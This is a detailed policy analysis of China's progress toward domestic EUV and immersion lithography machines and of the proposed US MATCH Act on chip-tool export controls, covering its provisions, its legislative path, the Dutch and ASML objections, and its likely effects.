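Several senior officials told Bloomberg that ASML had shipped Chinese customers transport equipment and other components for use with EUV machines, according to TechSpot, a technology news site that summarised Bloomberg's report. The officials would not provide documents, which they called too sensitive, and did not say they had proof of a complete machine in China.

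ASML told Reuters that it had never delivered an EUV machine to China, nor any components, modules or equipment designed specifically for one, according to trend.at's *ASML weist US-Bedenken über Chip-Anlage für China zurück* (2026). After a meeting with Lutnick in April, ASML had circulated a document in Washington titled "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China". The document listed 314 EUV machines in use worldwide and 26 out of service, none of them in China.

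The officials and ASML could be describing the same shipments. If some handling equipment works with both DUV and EUV machines, officials could call it EUV-related and ASML could still deny that it was specific to EUV. Neither side has published enough to check this. Even if the officials are right about the equipment, a transport frame or a spare part is weak evidence that China has a whole machine.

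Some industry observers ridiculed the idea that an EUV machine had reached China, mainly because of the machine's size and its need for expert installation and service, according to *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026). The claim was still disputed in mid-July. The Polish news report *USA alarmują, że Święty Graal technologii trafił do Chin. Holendrzy nie dowierzają* (Money.pl, 2026) included both Lutnick's suggestion and ASML's reply that it was impossible. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg would not explain why they had taken no public enforcement action if they suspected such a serious breach.

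### Why a smuggled machine would be hard to run

A smuggler would first have to take a machine from one of the few chipmakers and research centres that have one, and the owner would notice if it disappeared. ASML says that customers cannot move an EUV machine without its help, and that it automatically detects when one loses its connection. This detection protects the 314 machines in use well, but it is less effective for the 26 out of service, because a machine already switched off sends no warning. For those, ASML has to rely on its records of where they went.

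The buyer would then have to reassemble the machine from about 40 containers of parts. The mirrors have to line up to within a fraction of a nanometre, in a vacuum, and the laser has to hit each falling drop of tin. ASML's own engineers need a long time to install and calibrate a machine, even with the manuals, special tools and software.

Running it would be harder still. Tin from the plasma gradually dirties the nearest mirror, and other parts wear out. According to TechSpot, the machines need constant maintenance from ASML's engineers. Former ASML employees in China could do some of this work, but they would soon need spare parts that only ASML and its suppliers make.

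A smuggled machine would therefore be more useful to China as a model to copy than for making chips. China can also learn from separate parts, which are much easier to smuggle. But AEI points out that assembling a lithography machine from parts is much harder and slower than buying a complete one.

### The Shenzhen prototype

*Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), a Reuters investigation republished by Daily Sabah, cites two people with knowledge of the project who said that a team of former ASML engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine by reverse-engineering ASML's. The team completed it in early 2025. The prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor because attempts to build one as compact as ASML's failed, and the engineers made it many times larger to get more power.

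The Chinese government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates the companies and state institutes involved, which employ thousands of engineers. In 2019, China began offering semiconductor experts abroad signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). It especially sought recently retired, Chinese-born ASML engineers. Some received identity cards with false names and had to use those names at work.

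The project salvages parts from older ASML machines and buys others from ASML's suppliers through second-hand markets, sometimes using intermediaries that hide the buyer. Two sources said it also uses export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take apart and rebuild components from EUV and DUV machines. A camera films each desk, and the graduates receive a bonus when they succeed.

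The government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project said 2030 was more realistic. The account relies on anonymous sources, but it is detailed, and separate sources confirmed some details, including the false identities. It also includes the machine's failings, which someone inventing a story to impress foreigners would probably have left out.

Other claims have much less evidence to support them. Chinese media reported in March 2025 that Huawei would start trial production with an EUV machine that year and mass production in 2026, but no primary source confirmed this, according to Tom's Hardware. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* advises caution about Chinese lithography announcements in general, because rumours of domestic breakthroughs have circulated for years and proved false.

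### The light source

An EUV source has to be powerful enough to expose wafers quickly, steady enough to run day and night, and clean enough to keep tin off the mirrors. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that China will have made "meaningful progress" if its source meets these conditions.

Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, is one of the leading Chinese researchers. Lin's team at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months.

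The clearest public evidence of progress in 2026 was a prototype EUV light source exhibited by Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up founded in 2024. It works by firing a laser at tin, as ASML's machines do. The company claims that 90 percent of the components are Chinese and expects mass production in three to five years, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026).

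Langdao's specifications for its EUV light source include an output of more than 15 watts, a 1,000-watt laser and more than 100 hours of continuous operation. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) cautions that these are the company's own figures, and that the model on display may not have been the one they describe. By comparison, ASML was using 250-watt sources in 2018, according to *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) on the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu.

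If both companies measure power at the same point, Langdao's source is about a seventeenth as strong. A wafer that takes 20 seconds to expose at 250 watts would take about five and a half minutes at 15 watts. Langdao says it converts a little over 2 percent of the laser's power into EUV light. At that efficiency, a 250-watt source would need a laser of about 12,500 watts, and the machine would have to handle far more heat and tin debris. A 100-hour run is only about four days, while a fab needs its machines to work nearly all year.

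Langdao itself calls the model a low-power source. It may be better suited to inspecting masks and mirrors than to printing wafers, which takes more light. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, compared Langdao's work to that of Esol, a Korean company that makes EUV sources for inspection. Esol has also printed a pattern with its source, but Ahn said this had little significance for commercial chip production, according to *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026). Langdao is developing a more powerful source, which has passed proof of concept.

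### Other ways to make EUV light

Another way to make EUV light is laser-induced discharge plasma, in which a weaker laser vaporises some tin between two electrodes and a strong electric current heats the vapour into plasma. TechPowerUp suggested in 2025 that this could be more efficient and help China catch up faster, but the source would also have to be powerful and clean to be useful. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing want to use a particle accelerator instead, in which tight bunches of electrons circulate in a ring and emit EUV light together. The ring would have to be 100 to 150 metres around. Tom's Hardware describes the idea as still an academic project, although it has reportedly received money for a test site. An American company, xLight, is developing a different accelerator source to supply light to ASML's machines. Even with a working light source, China would still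 need the mirrors, the wafer stage and the rest of the machine.

### The mirrors

The mirrors are probably China's biggest problem. According to Reuters, the Shenzhen prototype lags behind ASML's machines largely because its engineers have struggled to obtain optics like Zeiss's mirrors, which take months to make.

Small differences in mirror quality matter because the light bounces off several mirrors in turn. Even the best EUV mirrors reflect only about 70 percent of it. With ten mirrors, less than 3 percent of the light reaches the wafer (0.7¹⁰). If each mirror reflected 60 percent, only 0.6 percent would get through, and the source would have to be almost five times as strong to compensate. Errors in a mirror's shape are worse, because they blur the pattern and a stronger source can't correct them.

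The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics (CIOMP) is the main Chinese institute working on EUV lithography. It found a way to feed EUV light into the prototype's optics, which allowed the machine to start operating in early 2025, but the optics still need a lot of refinement. In March 2025 CIOMP offered lithography researchers with doctorates "uncapped" salaries and research grants of up to 4 million yuan ($560,000).

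China can't order EUV mirrors from Zeiss. The Zeiss subsidiary that makes them works only with ASML, which owns 24.9 percent of it, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Chinese engineers could study second-hand mirrors, but they couldn't tell from a finished mirror how Zeiss polished and measured it.

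### The wafer stage

The wafer stage has to move the wafer quickly and stop it within nanometres of the right place for every exposure. In an EUV machine it also has to work in a vacuum, so it can't float on a cushion of air like the stages in some older DUV machines.

Beijing U-Precision Tech makes dual stages for a Chinese immersion machine, according to The Asset, a financial magazine. Dual stages let the machine measure one wafer while it exposes another. This experience would help the company build an EUV stage, but that stage would need a different design because it operates in a vacuum. The Reuters investigation did not identify who made the stage in the Shenzhen prototype.

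### Putting the parts together

An EUV machine with a good light source, mirrors and stage can still fail if these parts don't work together. Vibration from the stage can blur the image, and heat from the light can bend the mirrors. The machine's software, which has millions of lines of code, has to correct for these problems continuously.

The government and Huawei have taken on the role in Shenzhen that ASML plays in the Netherlands. They can pay suppliers to develop parts that have no obvious commercial return, which ASML could not always do. But ASML's suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf were already leaders in optics and lasers when they began working on EUV, while many of China's suppliers grew out of university projects. A fab also needs photoresist that reacts to EUV light. Chinese firms have barely started to develop it, and they have less than 1 percent of the market even for the resists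 used with DUV lasers, according to the AI Futures Project.

The engineers also need a good fab to test the machine in. TSMC's head of EUV described TSMC and ASML as "one team", because faults often appear only when a machine runs thousands of real wafers. SMIC has less experience than TSMC did, so it may find it harder to tell whether the lithography machine or another step caused a wafer to fail.

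### How long ASML took

ASML needed about 18 years to get from its first working EUV prototype to commercial chips.

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1997 | An industry consortium, EUV LLC, begins commercial development |
| 1999 | ASML joins the consortium |
| 2001 | ASML builds its first working prototype |
| 2006–2008 | ASML ships demonstration machines |
| 2010 | ASML completes its first full prototype, the NXE:3100 |
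| 2017–2018 | ASML ships its first machines for high-volume production |
| 2019 | Samsung and TSMC use EUV in commercial production |
| 2020 | TSMC makes 5 nm chips with EUV |

The first electronics with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019, according to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024).

When China might make 5 nm chips with its own EUV machines depends on which of ASML's early machines the Shenzhen prototype resembles. The AI Futures Project likens it to the demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008, because it relies on foreign parts and can't yet do what a full prototype should. TSMC's 5 nm production came 12 to 14 years after those machines, so at the same pace China would reach that stage between 2037 and 2039. If the prototype is closer to ASML's first one, from 2001, China would get there in 2044.

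### Chinese immersion machines

China is much closer to making its own immersion DUV machines than its own EUV machines. Domestic DUV machines would protect its fabs if ASML stopped selling and servicing the ones they use now. For years this work produced little. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the traditional leader, was founded in 2002. In the early 2010s it earned about $50 million from a machine that used 248 nm light, then dropped the product for lack of interest. In 2011 it built a prototype 193 nm dry machine, intended for 90 nm chips, but it has sold hardly any.

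SMEE's immersion machine, meant for 28 nm chips, has existed mainly in statements and rumours, according to the AI Futures Project. In December 2023 one of SMEE's shareholders announced online that SMEE had developed the machine, but quickly deleted the post. The Asset says a 28 nm immersion machine from SMEE is already in customer testing, which is hard to reconcile with so little other evidence.

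Yuliangsheng, a newer company affiliated with the Huawei-linked toolmaker SiCarrier, seems to have moved faster. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing a Yuliangsheng immersion machine designed for 28 nm chips, and that mass production could start in 2027.

Production started sooner than that. In July 2026 The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion machines and planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Reuters identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Aishengna has taken over teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. The Huawei group and the older toolmakers had been competing for funds and influence, according to American Affairs, so combining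 their teams may reduce duplicated work.

SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT are due to receive the first machines. Most of the parts are Chinese, but some critical ones come from Japan, and late deliveries from suppliers have limited production, according to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) by ChinaTechNews staff. In November SMEE also showed a new range of lithography machines. It claimed that over 90 percent of the key components in its chipmaking models were Chinese and that these models were entering volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026).

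Twenty machines a year would be about a quarter of the number of immersion machines China probably bought from ASML in 2025. They would replace less than a quarter of the capacity because, according to Reuters' source, Aishengna's machine was far from matching ASML's and needed more testing. Analysts at JP Morgan warned that making a handful of machines is different from making ones that stay fast, accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers.

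Whether the machines can help make AI chips depends mostly on whether their overlay is good enough for multiple patterning at 7 nm, and Aishengna has published no figures. ASML needed eight years to get from machines like Yuliangsheng's prototype to the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips. TSMC started volume production at 7 nm three years after that. But even a mediocre Chinese machine could be useful, because SMIC could print the coarser layers with it and keep its ASML machines for the finest ones.

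Chinese fabs have had little reason to try domestic machines. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to use one in its fab. Most production lines still use ASML or Nikon machines, according to Nikkei. This lack of use has slowed Chinese toolmakers, which need data from real production to improve their machines. SMIC's tests are therefore better evidence of progress than trade-fair displays.

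Forecasts for immersion machines differ partly because they predict different milestones. The AI Futures Project expects China to use its own machines for large-scale 7 nm production around 2035. The Swiss bank UBS expects high-volume production of immersion machines in two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Both could be right if the first machines made in volume are only good enough for older chips. July's news makes an earlier date for 7 nm more likely, but five machines that still need testing don't disprove the AI Futures Project's forecast, although ChinaTechNews presented them as an embarrassment to the project.

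### When could China have a usable EUV machine?

Forecasts for EUV range from 2028 to the 2040s, but the earliest and latest dates refer to different achievements.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
| ASML's chief executive | 2024 | China is 10 to 15 years behind |
| People close to the Shenzhen project | December 2025 | Working chips from the prototype by about 2030; the official goal is 2028 |
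| Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis | March 2026 | Pre-commercial EUV machines by 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | June 2026 | Large-scale commercial use in the late 2030s or early 2040s |
| UBS | September 2026 | No EUV machines within a decade |

Patel and the AI Futures Project disagree less than their dates suggest. ASML had what could be called pre-commercial EUV machines from 2006 until 2019, so China could have a pre-commercial machine in 2030 and still need many years to make it reliable. The Shenzhen project could likewise meet its target and still need many years, because making a few working chips would not require the speed or reliability that a factory needs.

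UBS bases its view partly on a surge of Chinese patents on light sources and lasers, which it sees as a sign of progress. But it puts China about where ASML was in 2004, roughly 15 years before EUV reached mass production. At ASML's pace, Chinese EUV would reach mass production in about 2041.

The AI Futures Project based a second estimate on the 23 years the whole industry took to get from the start of the consortium in 1997 to TSMC's 5 nm chips in 2020. China made EUV a goal in 2015 and began serious commercial development around 2021, so adding 23 years gives 2038 or 2044, depending on the starting date. The method relies on a single example.

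China has several advantages that ASML lacked. It knows that EUV works, and that tin works better than xenon, which ASML tried first. It can hire people who have built the machines, buy some of the parts and steal designs. In 2019 a court awarded ASML $845 million against a former engineer accused of taking trade secrets, but the engineer declared bankruptcy and continues to work in Beijing with state support. AI could also speed up software and simulation, though much of the work is still physical experiments. But China has weaker suppliers and less experienced chipmakers than ASML had, and export controls limit its access to other equipment it needs for testing.

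The Korean experts Jo interviewed doubted that China could develop a viable machine within ten years. Ahn thought prototype announcements might be meant to persuade Washington that its controls are futile. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, pointed out that state-funded researchers are under pressure to show results and can attract more money by publicising them. These are good reasons to be sceptical of machines that China shows publicly, but they apply less to the Shenzhen prototype, which it kept secret.

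I think a Chinese EUV machine could start to matter before it meets the AI Futures Project's standard of large-scale commercial use. ASML's customers wanted machines that would make them money, but the Chinese state might accept slow and expensive ones, as it already accepts SMIC's low yields. A fab that processes 20,000 wafers a month and uses EUV for 15 layers would need 300,000 exposures a month. A machine that exposes 150 wafers an hour and runs 600 hours a month could do 90,000, so the fab would need four. If Chinese machines were a tenth as fast, it would need 34. That would be very expensive, but the Chinese government has already shown it will spend heavily on chips.

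Subsidies can make up for a slow machine, but not for one whose mirrors blur the pattern or whose stage puts it in the wrong place. ASML's customers will also have moved on to more advanced chips. If China begins making 5 nm chips with its own EUV machines in 2037, it will be 17 years after TSMC began making them.

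## What would the MATCH Act change, and would it work?

The MATCH Act would give the Netherlands and Japan a deadline to stop selling immersion machines to China, and would extend US law to those machines if they refused. Congressional negotiators agreed in early December 2026 to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not passed by 7 December.

The bill would slow the growth of China's chip industry more than it would cut current output, because Chinese fabs already own several hundred ASML machines. To affect those, the United States would have to stop ASML from servicing them, and negotiators have weakened that part of the bill.

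### The Trump administration and chip tools

The second Trump administration has been cautious about new controls on chip tools. Its main step was the "affiliates rule" of September 2025, which extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one. This made it harder for companies such as SMIC to buy restricted tools through subsidiaries. In October China announced broad controls on rare earths, metals that go into magnets, motors and chipmaking machines. Trump then agreed a truce with China's president, Xi Jinping, and on 10 November the administration suspended the rule for a year, according to *Bolting the door on China's chipmaking machines*, an unsigned online explainer on the MATCH Act.

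In June 2026 the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for AI. This did not settle the dispute over the MATCH Act, a bill the White House has distanced itself from. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026), a senior European official said the White House had described the bill to the EU as Congress's own initiative.

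### Which tools and companies the bill covers

MATCH stands for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, announced the act on 2 April 2026, with Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, among the cosponsors. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the House version the same day with ten cosponsors, five from each party.

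The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would put countrywide restrictions on tools that China cannot make well enough or in large enough numbers, whoever the buyer is. The bill names all immersion DUV machines, as well as tools for cryogenic etching, depositing cobalt and making the vertical connections in stacked memory. It exempts existing fabs in China that foreign companies own and run, such as Samsung's.

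The bill would also bar certain Chinese companies from importing any item that US law could reach, even if its only American link was a chip made with an American tool. That covers nearly any modern machine, so SMIC would lose access to new dry DUV machines too. The ban would also apply to Huawei, Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, any other Chinese-owned fab that makes advanced chips, and all Chinese toolmakers, as well as to all these companies' subsidiaries and joint-venture partners.

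The binding parts of both the House and Senate versions of the MATCH Act cover every Chinese toolmaker. *Bolting the door* calls the House version broader because it names 15 Chinese companies, ten of them toolmakers, while the Senate version names five. But these lists appear in a section that only states the opinion of Congress.

Most of these immersion machines already need a Dutch licence, which the Dutch government has often granted. Under the MATCH Act, licences would normally be refused.

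The House Foreign Affairs Committee narrowed the bill in April. Its version, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), no longer names Huawei or Hua Hong, and covers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC only where US rules already restrict them. Hua Hong could still buy dry machines for fabs that make ordinary chips, but a Hua Hong fab making 7 nm chips would face the full restrictions. The bill now defines lithography machines by their entry numbers on the US control list, but does not apply one of the limits in the entry for older models. That limit is most likely the one on overlay, so the bill should still cover all immersion machines.

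### What happens if an ally does not follow

Under the Senate bill, US officials would start talks with allied governments immediately and list the restricted tools and fabs within 60 days. After 150 days, they would have to certify whether each allied country that makes such tools had matched the US controls.

If a country had not matched American controls, the Commerce Department would have to claim authority over the machines that country exports, restrict the use of essential parts in them, or both. The House committee's version lists deep ultraviolet light sources, which ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes in San Diego, among the parts that officials should review. In 2019 American officials threatened to withhold Cymer's parts altogether, which would also have hurt Intel and TSMC. A rule that only forbids using the parts in machines for China would avoid hurting those companies.

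The House committee's version would also remove the exemptions from US rules that allies such as the Netherlands and Japan have had since December 2024.

The Senate bill would leave the administration more choice than the House versions. Under the Senate bill, US controls would apply to an ally's machines only after officials certified that diplomacy had failed and that further delay would harm national security. An administration that wanted to avoid a quarrel with the ally could put off the certification, although it would miss a legal deadline. Under the House versions, the controls would apply unless officials certified that every ally had complied.

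| | Senate bill | Original House bill | House committee version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Licences for tools | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at restricted fabs | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with no stated policy of denial |
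| When the law expires | Never | After five years | After five years |

If Trump signed the bill on 20 December 2026, the 150-day deadline would fall on 19 May 2027 and the 240-day deadline on 17 August. The longest extensions would give allies until August or October.

### How the bill treats servicing

All three versions define servicing broadly, to include repairs, calibration, software updates, training and troubleshooting. The definition covers remote help, such as advice by phone, as well as visits to the fab.

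The Senate bill and the original House bill, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require officials to refuse licences for this work at restricted fabs. The House committee's version would still require a licence but would not require officials to refuse it.

The committee's wording on servicing is ambiguous. A later clause requires officials to certify each year that they review servicing licences "under the same standard". This could mean that American officials should apply the same standard as allied officials. But the preceding clause sets a presumption of denial for exports, so a strict administration could argue that it also applies to servicing.

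### From April to December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the MATCH Act on 22 April by 36 votes to 8, according to *Bolting the door*. The bill was more contentious than two other export-control bills, which the committee approved unanimously at the same meeting (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The committee had already removed many of the MATCH Act's original restrictions, a change that *Bolting the door* attributes to industry lobbying. The removed restrictions included countrywide limits on cryogenic etching tools. Lam Research and Tokyo Electron make these tools, according to *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*, an April news report.

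In July House leaders added the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. Beijing condemned the three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) on 22 July, largely along party lines, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers the US government. The vote is therefore a poor measure of support for the MATCH Act, which has prominent backers in both parties. The Senate was still stalled on its own defence bill at the time.

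On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His support mattered because his committee handles the MATCH Act in the Senate. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Scott approved three bills: the MATCH Act; the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months; and the Chip Security Act, which would require tracking of exported AI chips.

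Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed and, citing Bloomberg, says they were expected to release the defence bill within days. There was no sign of a final text by 7 December. That day IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks, who wrote the AI Overwatch Act, was still urging the Senate to pass the legislation.

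According to Faisal, the compromise gives allies 150 days to match US controls. Companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted tools in China, but would not face an outright ban. Negotiators therefore seem to have combined the Senate's deadline with the House committee's approach to servicing. Faisal does not say whether the law would expire after five years.

Congress could still drop the MATCH Act from the annual defence bill, the NDAA. In 2025 Nvidia, with the White House's support, successfully lobbied to have a similar chip measure removed from that year's bill. But Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so if the MATCH Act stays in, it will very probably become law.

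### The Dutch campaign against the bill

The Dutch government objects that the MATCH Act would let Washington decide what a Dutch company may export, which it calls "unacceptable between partners". The foreign minister raised the matter in Beijing, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten appealed to Congress. In November, members of the Dutch parliament backed the government and urged it to resist the bill, according to ifeng's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口* (2026), a Chinese news report based on DIGITIMES. Some members wanted European measures to protect ASML.

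The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export controls through consultation, and that one ally should not impose them on the others. European leaders can raise this with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but Congress may have settled the bill's text by then, and Trump can answer that the bill was Congress's idea.

ASML has called the bill a bad idea. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had already said that it was "getting harder and harder" to present American pressure as a matter of national security, and that the motives were mostly economic. The House committee's version gives this complaint some support, because it forbids officials from extending the deadline in a way that would harm American companies' technological lead over companies from allied countries. Supporters would answer that the bill is meant to hold all toolmakers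 to the same rules.

Europeans also complain that ASML would lose sales while American companies kept selling AI chips to China. This argument was strong when the administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in December 2025, but it is weaker now because Nvidia has stopped those sales and the same defence bill would ban its better chips. American toolmakers would also lose Chinese sales under the MATCH Act.

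Estimates of ASML's losses depend on how broadly one reads the bill. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the losses at up to $9 billion. This can only be an upper limit, because it is nearly all of ASML's expected Chinese sales for 2026, and ASML could still sell dry machines to many Chinese fabs and supply the exempt foreign-owned ones.

JPMorgan expects a smaller loss, about 10 percent of ASML's 2028 revenue, according to 葉. A rough calculation gives a similar result. Chinese customers will probably spend about €7.5 billion on ASML's machines in 2026, and immersion machines make up around three-quarters of such spending. If ASML lost all its sales of immersion machines to China, it would lose about €5.6 billion, or 13 percent of its total revenue.

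### How much would it hold China back?

Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argues that "without these tools, China can't make their own chips" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) says the bill would close loopholes that let China service its machines and let some companies buy what others cannot.

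Mast is right that SMIC depends on ASML's immersion machines for its finest layers, and that no Chinese machine can yet replace them. But China already owns far more of these machines than Huawei's AI chips require. Even if ASML never sold China another one, SMIC would have enough to make many more AI chips, if it could keep the machines running.

A ban on sales would do more to limit China's production of ordinary chips at nodes such as 28 nm, which also need immersion machines. *Bolting the door* criticises the bill for ignoring China's growing share of the world's older chips, up from 17 percent in 2015 to 31 percent in 2023. The bill would not restrict imports of these chips into the United States, but it would make it much harder for China to build new fabs for the more advanced of them.

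This is a heavy burden on ordinary chipmaking for a bill aimed at AI and weapons. Supporters' best reply is that a government that licenses a machine for ordinary chips cannot easily stop a fab from using it for advanced ones. The Senate bill's sponsors would rather refuse machines for both uses than rely on checks after delivery.

Over the next few years, the bill may affect China's supply of AI chips more through high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei is short of, than through lithography. CXMT will need more tools, some of them Japanese, to expand its production of this memory in 2027, and export controls currently cover few of the tools for stacking the memory chips. The Senate bill would restrict sales to anywhere in China of tools for making the vertical connections through the stack, and all versions would restrict other sales to CXMT's advanced fabs.

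Chinese companies would also have time to stock up before the rules took effect. China probably bought about 80 immersion machines from ASML in 2025. At that rate, it could receive about 33 more in 150 days, or 53 in 240. The bill would require officials who extend the deadline to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling. But until the rules took effect, only the Dutch government could stop the shipments, by refusing licences.

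The supporters' case is therefore strongest on servicing, because a fab can't stockpile engineers. But the December compromise leaves decisions on servicing to the Commerce Department. An administration that suspended the affiliates rule under pressure from China might also grant licences for servicing, or offer them in a trade deal.

### Would it help China's toolmakers?

ASML argues that cutting China off would help Chinese rivals develop faster. The growth of Chinese toolmakers since 2022 gives this argument some support. According to the explainer *Bolting the door*, their share of the Chinese market rose from about 13 percent before 2022 to 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025, and reached 42 percent in etching and deposition tools. These figures are only a rough guide, because the explainer gives no sources for them and elsewhere puts the overall share at about 30 percent.

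Some of the growth in Chinese toolmakers' sales came from a larger market. The five largest foreign suppliers sold China $38 billion of equipment in 2024, up from about $23 billion in 2022. If these five made all the foreign sales, and Chinese toolmakers' share of the market rose from 13 percent in 2022 to 25 percent in 2024, Chinese toolmakers' sales rose from about $3.4 billion to $12.7 billion. With a constant 13 percent share, they would have reached only $6.6 billion. On these assumptions, about a third of the increase came from the larger market and two-thirds from the toolmakers' larger share.

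The controls probably caused part of that gain in share. Before 2022, Chinese fabs had good reasons to prefer proven foreign tools. Once the US cut some fabs off from American suppliers, those fabs had to try Chinese suppliers, and others had reason to fear they would be next. Toolmakers improve their products by seeing how they perform in real fabs, so these first orders would have helped the Chinese toolmakers win more.

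But the Chinese state had been investing in its chip industry through the Big Fund since 2014 and was already trying to replace foreign tools. So Chinese toolmakers would have gained some of this share without the controls, though probably more slowly. The market figures cannot show how much more slowly, because no comparable country had the same subsidies and demand without the controls.

Comparing different tools does not settle the matter either. Chinese companies gained most in etching and deposition, where US controls restricted American suppliers in 2022, and sold hardly any immersion machines while most Chinese fabs could still buy ASML's. This is consistent with ASML's argument. But lithography is also harder to master, and a ban creates demand for a domestic machine without ensuring that anyone can build one that works. ASML has been unable to supply an EUV machine to China since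 2019, and no company there sells one.

For immersion machines, ASML is probably right that a cut-off would help its Chinese rivals. SMIC and others would have to accept machines they would now reject, and their engineers would help fix the faults. A cut-off would change the Chinese government's behaviour less, since it was already paying for this work. The Shanghai company Aishengna started making immersion machines in 2026, while ASML was still selling its own to China.

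Unlike earlier controls, the bill would restrict sales of parts to every Chinese toolmaker, which weakens ASML's argument. Some critical parts in Aishengna's machines come from Japan, and losing them could delay the machines just as Chinese fabs began to need them. The rule might not cover some parts, however, because it applies only to goods with a link to American technology. Chinese toolmakers could also buy parts through front companies, as the Shenzhen EUV project reportedly does.

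A cut-off would therefore probably leave China with fewer and worse immersion machines for several years, but a stronger lithography industry in the 2030s. Whether that trade-off is good for the United States depends largely on how much the next few years matter in AI.

### Would China retaliate?

China would probably retaliate, since it has answered earlier controls by restricting mineral exports. In December 2024 it banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and Chinese antimony exports then fell by about 97 percent, according to *Bolting the door*. China suspended the ban as part of the 2025 truce, but it controls about 99 percent of the world's gallium and 60 percent of its magnets.

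The United States kept its December 2024 rules in place, but in 2025 it suspended the affiliates rule after China restricted rare earth exports. Beijing has therefore learned that pressure can work on the current administration.

Supporters want the controls in a law partly because a president can't suspend a law as easily as a regulation. A law would make Chinese threats less useful, but it would also leave Trump with fewer concessions to offer in a crisis. Beijing would still have a reason to press for servicing licences.

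China could also retaliate against the allies. *Bolting the door* reports that Toyota privately warned the Japanese government that China might cut off critical minerals in response to chip-tool controls. The bill offers Japan and the Netherlands little protection against such retaliation. The Senate version mentions "positive incentives" for countries that adopt the controls but does not specify any.

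### Would toolmakers have less money for research?

The three big American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, earned about $19 billion in China in 2025. They would lose only part of that, because the bill allows many sales of less advanced tools, but critics warn that losing sales in China would leave the companies less to spend on research.

ASML can bear the loss better now than it could two years ago. Its revenue outside China was about €18 billion in 2024, and it expects about €36 billion in 2026, largely because of demand for EUV machines. JPMorgan estimates that it would lose a tenth of its 2028 revenue. That would hurt shareholders, but ASML would still have far more money for research than in 2024. The argument would be stronger in a slump, when Chinese orders might sustain suppliers, as they sustained ASML's DUV business in 2024.

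### Would the allies comply?

Earlier disputes suggest that the Dutch government would protest and then adopt much of what Washington wanted. It did this for older immersion machines in September 2024 and for measuring and inspection tools in January 2025, which let it keep the power to decide on ASML's export licences.

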